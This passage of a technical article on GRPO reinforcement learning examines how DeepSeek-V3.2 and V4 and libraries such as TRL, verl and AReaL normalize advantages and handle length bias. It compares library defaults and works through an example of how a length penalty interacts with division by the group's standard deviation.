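DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted only one of Dr. GRPO's two deletions. Its loss still divides each response's contribution by that response's length, so it still penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek also used a length penalty in the reward, which has the opposite effect of discouraging long responses.

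Mean subtraction makes a length penalty easier to control, because the penalty's weight no longer cancels in unanimous groups. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model trained with a reduced length penalty to explore longer reasoning. DeepSeek does not link the reduced penalty to its choice of formula, and the experiments in which models collapsed under shaping terms came later.

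### Other changes in the same recipe

DeepSeek lists four additions that it made to stabilize training:

- a corrected estimate of the KL penalty
- a rule for discarding some outdated responses
- a record of which parts of the network processed each token during sampling, so that training updates the same parts
- a matching restriction on which tokens the model can choose during sampling and training

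The report calls the third addition crucial for the stability of its models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. It does not compare training with and without the standard-deviation division, so it does not show whether the simpler advantage made the run stable.

DeepSeek's rule for discarding outdated responses adds another dependence on the group, through the sign of the advantage. DeepSeek uses each large batch of responses for several updates, so the model has already changed by the later updates. The trainer discards a response if its advantage is negative and the model's probabilities for it have drifted too far from those at sampling. It keeps responses with positive advantages regardless of drift.

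With graded rewards, the group mean determines whether training reinforces or discards a response that has drifted past the limit. If such a response scores 6, training reinforces it when the group's mean is 5 and discards it when the mean is 7. The proof that the baseline averages out assumes that both cases contribute to the update, so it fails for these responses. DeepSeek nevertheless found that discarding the below-average ones improved stability in some runs that would otherwise have been unstable, which may justify a small bias.

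### Distillation in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe in which group comparison affects the final model only indirectly. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for separate domains, using GRPO with settings "closely aligned" with its earlier work. The formula is uncertain because that earlier work includes GRPO both with and without division by the group's standard deviation. Mean subtraction alone is more likely, since the pipeline adapts the one for DeepSeek-V3.2.

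For DeepSeek-V3.2, a final stage of reinforcement learning had combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek-V4 replaces that stage with on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of the specialists. With N specialists E₁ to E_N and weights wᵢ, the loss is

Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ Eᵢ)

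This loss does not compare responses with one another, so a response's learning signal at this stage does not depend on the others in its group. Normalization in earlier training can still affect the student through the more than ten specialists it learns from. If normalization had made one of them overconfident, the student would learn to copy that overconfidence.

DeepSeek also identifies a source of length bias outside the loss formula. Its computing cluster can interrupt a response while the model is generating it. If the software restarted interrupted responses from scratch, short ones would be more likely to finish, and training would favour them. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as it is generated and resuming from the last one saved. Two developers using the same advantage formula could therefore see different trends in response length if their sampling software handles interruptions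 differently.

DeepSeek-V4 also comes in modes with different amounts of reasoning. To create them, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with different length penalties and context windows. Answer length in these models is partly a design choice, so it is poor evidence about the side effects of normalization.

### What open weights allow

A model's weights do not record how the trainer computed advantages, so outsiders need the developer's report or training code to find the formula. With open weights, they can train the model further and compare formulas themselves, as many of the experiments described above did with Alibaba's Qwen models.

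That option is not available for Alibaba's largest new model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max. Alibaba kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the company did release the weights of a smaller model in December. Independent researchers can therefore still test smaller Qwen4 models, but the results may not carry over to the flagship.

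### Defaults in training libraries

Many developers never write an advantage formula because their software supplies one. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, in the TRL documentation, lists three values for the setting `scale_rewards`. The default, `"group"`, divides by the group's standard deviation, `"batch"` divides by the batch's, and `"none"` skips the division. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same default.

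| Library and version | Treatment of the standard deviation in GRPO | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, development version after 1.6.0 | Group's, by default | Batch's, or none |
| Unsloth | Group's, by default | Batch's, among others |
| verl, 0.4.0 and 0.5 | Group's, in the standard GRPO setup | None, through `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` |
| AReaL | Batch's, in the GRPO preset | None, in the Dr. GRPO and RLOO presets |

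An early edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes only a switch for turning off division by the standard deviation. The edition for version 0.22.1 adds an option to divide by the batch's standard deviation and credits it to *Part I*, whose best combination paired it with the group's mean. The group's standard deviation was still the default after version 1.6.0.

TRL's defaults also differ from the original GRPO in leaving out the KL penalty and averaging the loss over tokens. Hugging Face marks GRPO's original loss aggregation as "not recommended due to length bias". Another option, `bnpo`, averages over the tokens that one device processes at a time. This can bring the length bias back when users put only one response on each device to save memory, because the loss is then divided by that response's own length, as in the original GRPO.

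Keeping the division as the default does little harm on the mathematics tasks where controlled comparisons found small differences. But TRL applies the same default to any reward function, including probability scores and brevity penalties, for which the division did serious harm in experiments. By default, TRL also adds up multiple rewards before normalizing them, which can cancel the effect of a small weight on one of them. Users can instead choose GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, but they have to know about the problem first.

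Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of an update depends on the scale of the rewards and the make-up of the batch. This is consistent with the agent experiment, where mean subtraction alone performed far worse than both kinds of division, probably because its updates were too small. This dependence is a reason to adjust the learning rate when removing the division, and a plausible reason for a general-purpose library to keep the division.

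NVIDIA's NeMo RL library has a function that divides advantages by a standard deviation plus a small constant. The constant, 10⁻⁶ according to *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, is far too small to stop the division from amplifying small reward differences caused by shaping terms.

### One name for several methods

Hugging Face's configuration for Dr. GRPO sets the loss to `"dr_grpo"` but does not mention `scale_rewards`. The loss setting only replaces the length divisor with a constant. If `scale_rewards` still defaults to the group's standard deviation, a user who copies the configuration removes the length bias but keeps the division by standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO was also meant to remove.

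verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three changes for Dr. GRPO: a constant length divisor, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. The runs that Yu labels Dr. GRPO changed only the last of these. Two experiments under the same name can therefore have no change in common, which may explain some disagreements about whether Dr. GRPO helps.

verl's documentation also misleadingly attributes GRPO's longer wrong answers to the normalization of rewards within the group, then recommends dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length. Reward normalization and length division are separate operations, and dividing by each response's length is the more likely cause of the longer answers. A user who followed the explanation and removed only the division by the standard deviation would probably leave most of the length bias in place.

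The name GRPO does not reliably indicate how advantages are normalized. inclusionAI's *grpo series*, which documents the library AReaL, lists a GRPO preset that normalizes advantages with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. It describes this as the original DeepSeekMath formulation, but DeepSeekMath used the group's mean and standard deviation. The preset alone does not compare responses within a group, although separately normalizing the rewards beforehand could restore that comparison. AReaL's Dr. GRPO preset does subtract the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, but inclusionAI's *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)* calls it experimental and possibly unstable.

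### Filters and length penalties in DAPO

Dynamic sampling makes the choice of library matter more. In verl, the field `filter_groups.metric` sets which number the filter compares. The official DAPO recipes use `acc` (accuracy). The documented alternatives include `score` and `seq_reward`, and Yu points out that their meaning depends on the code that computes the rewards. A setting that is harmless in one project can lead to collapse in another where the score includes a brevity penalty, as it did in his experiments.

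TRL does not support dynamic sampling, so its version of DAPO keeps groups that the original would discard. Hugging Face's DAPO settings include a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and rises to 1 at the limit of 20,480. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong and one of them runs 410 tokens past the start of the penalty, which lowers its reward by 0.1. With the default division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is −3.87, and it would be almost the same if the answer were only 50 tokens over. Without that division, the advantage would be −0.094 at 410 tokens over and −0.011 at 50.

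This combination has the same elements that led to the collapses described earlier: a shaping term, all-fail groups and division by the group's standard deviation. It is probably less dangerous than the brevity penalty that Yu tested, because the model can write a solution as long as 16,384 tokens and still earn the full reward for length.

TRL's built-in monitoring could miss all-fail groups when training uses a length penalty. It reports the share of responses from groups in which every response has the same total reward, which Hugging Face interprets as groups with all answers correct or all wrong. If the length penalty gives the wrong answers different rewards, an all-fail group no longer counts toward that share. Users who want to follow the advice to monitor all-fail groups have to record correctness separately.

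### Findings that the defaults leave out

In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision gave one of the largest improvements and mattered far more than the choice of normalization. Hugging Face's TRL library includes this as an option, but it is off by default and works only for models with separate input and output word representations.

TRL also sets AdamW's constant ε to 10⁻⁸, while Khatri and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁵. When gradients are very small, the larger ε means that removing the division changes the update size more. So the near-equality that Khatri and colleagues found between normalization methods may not hold for someone who changes only `scale_rewards` and keeps TRL's other defaults.
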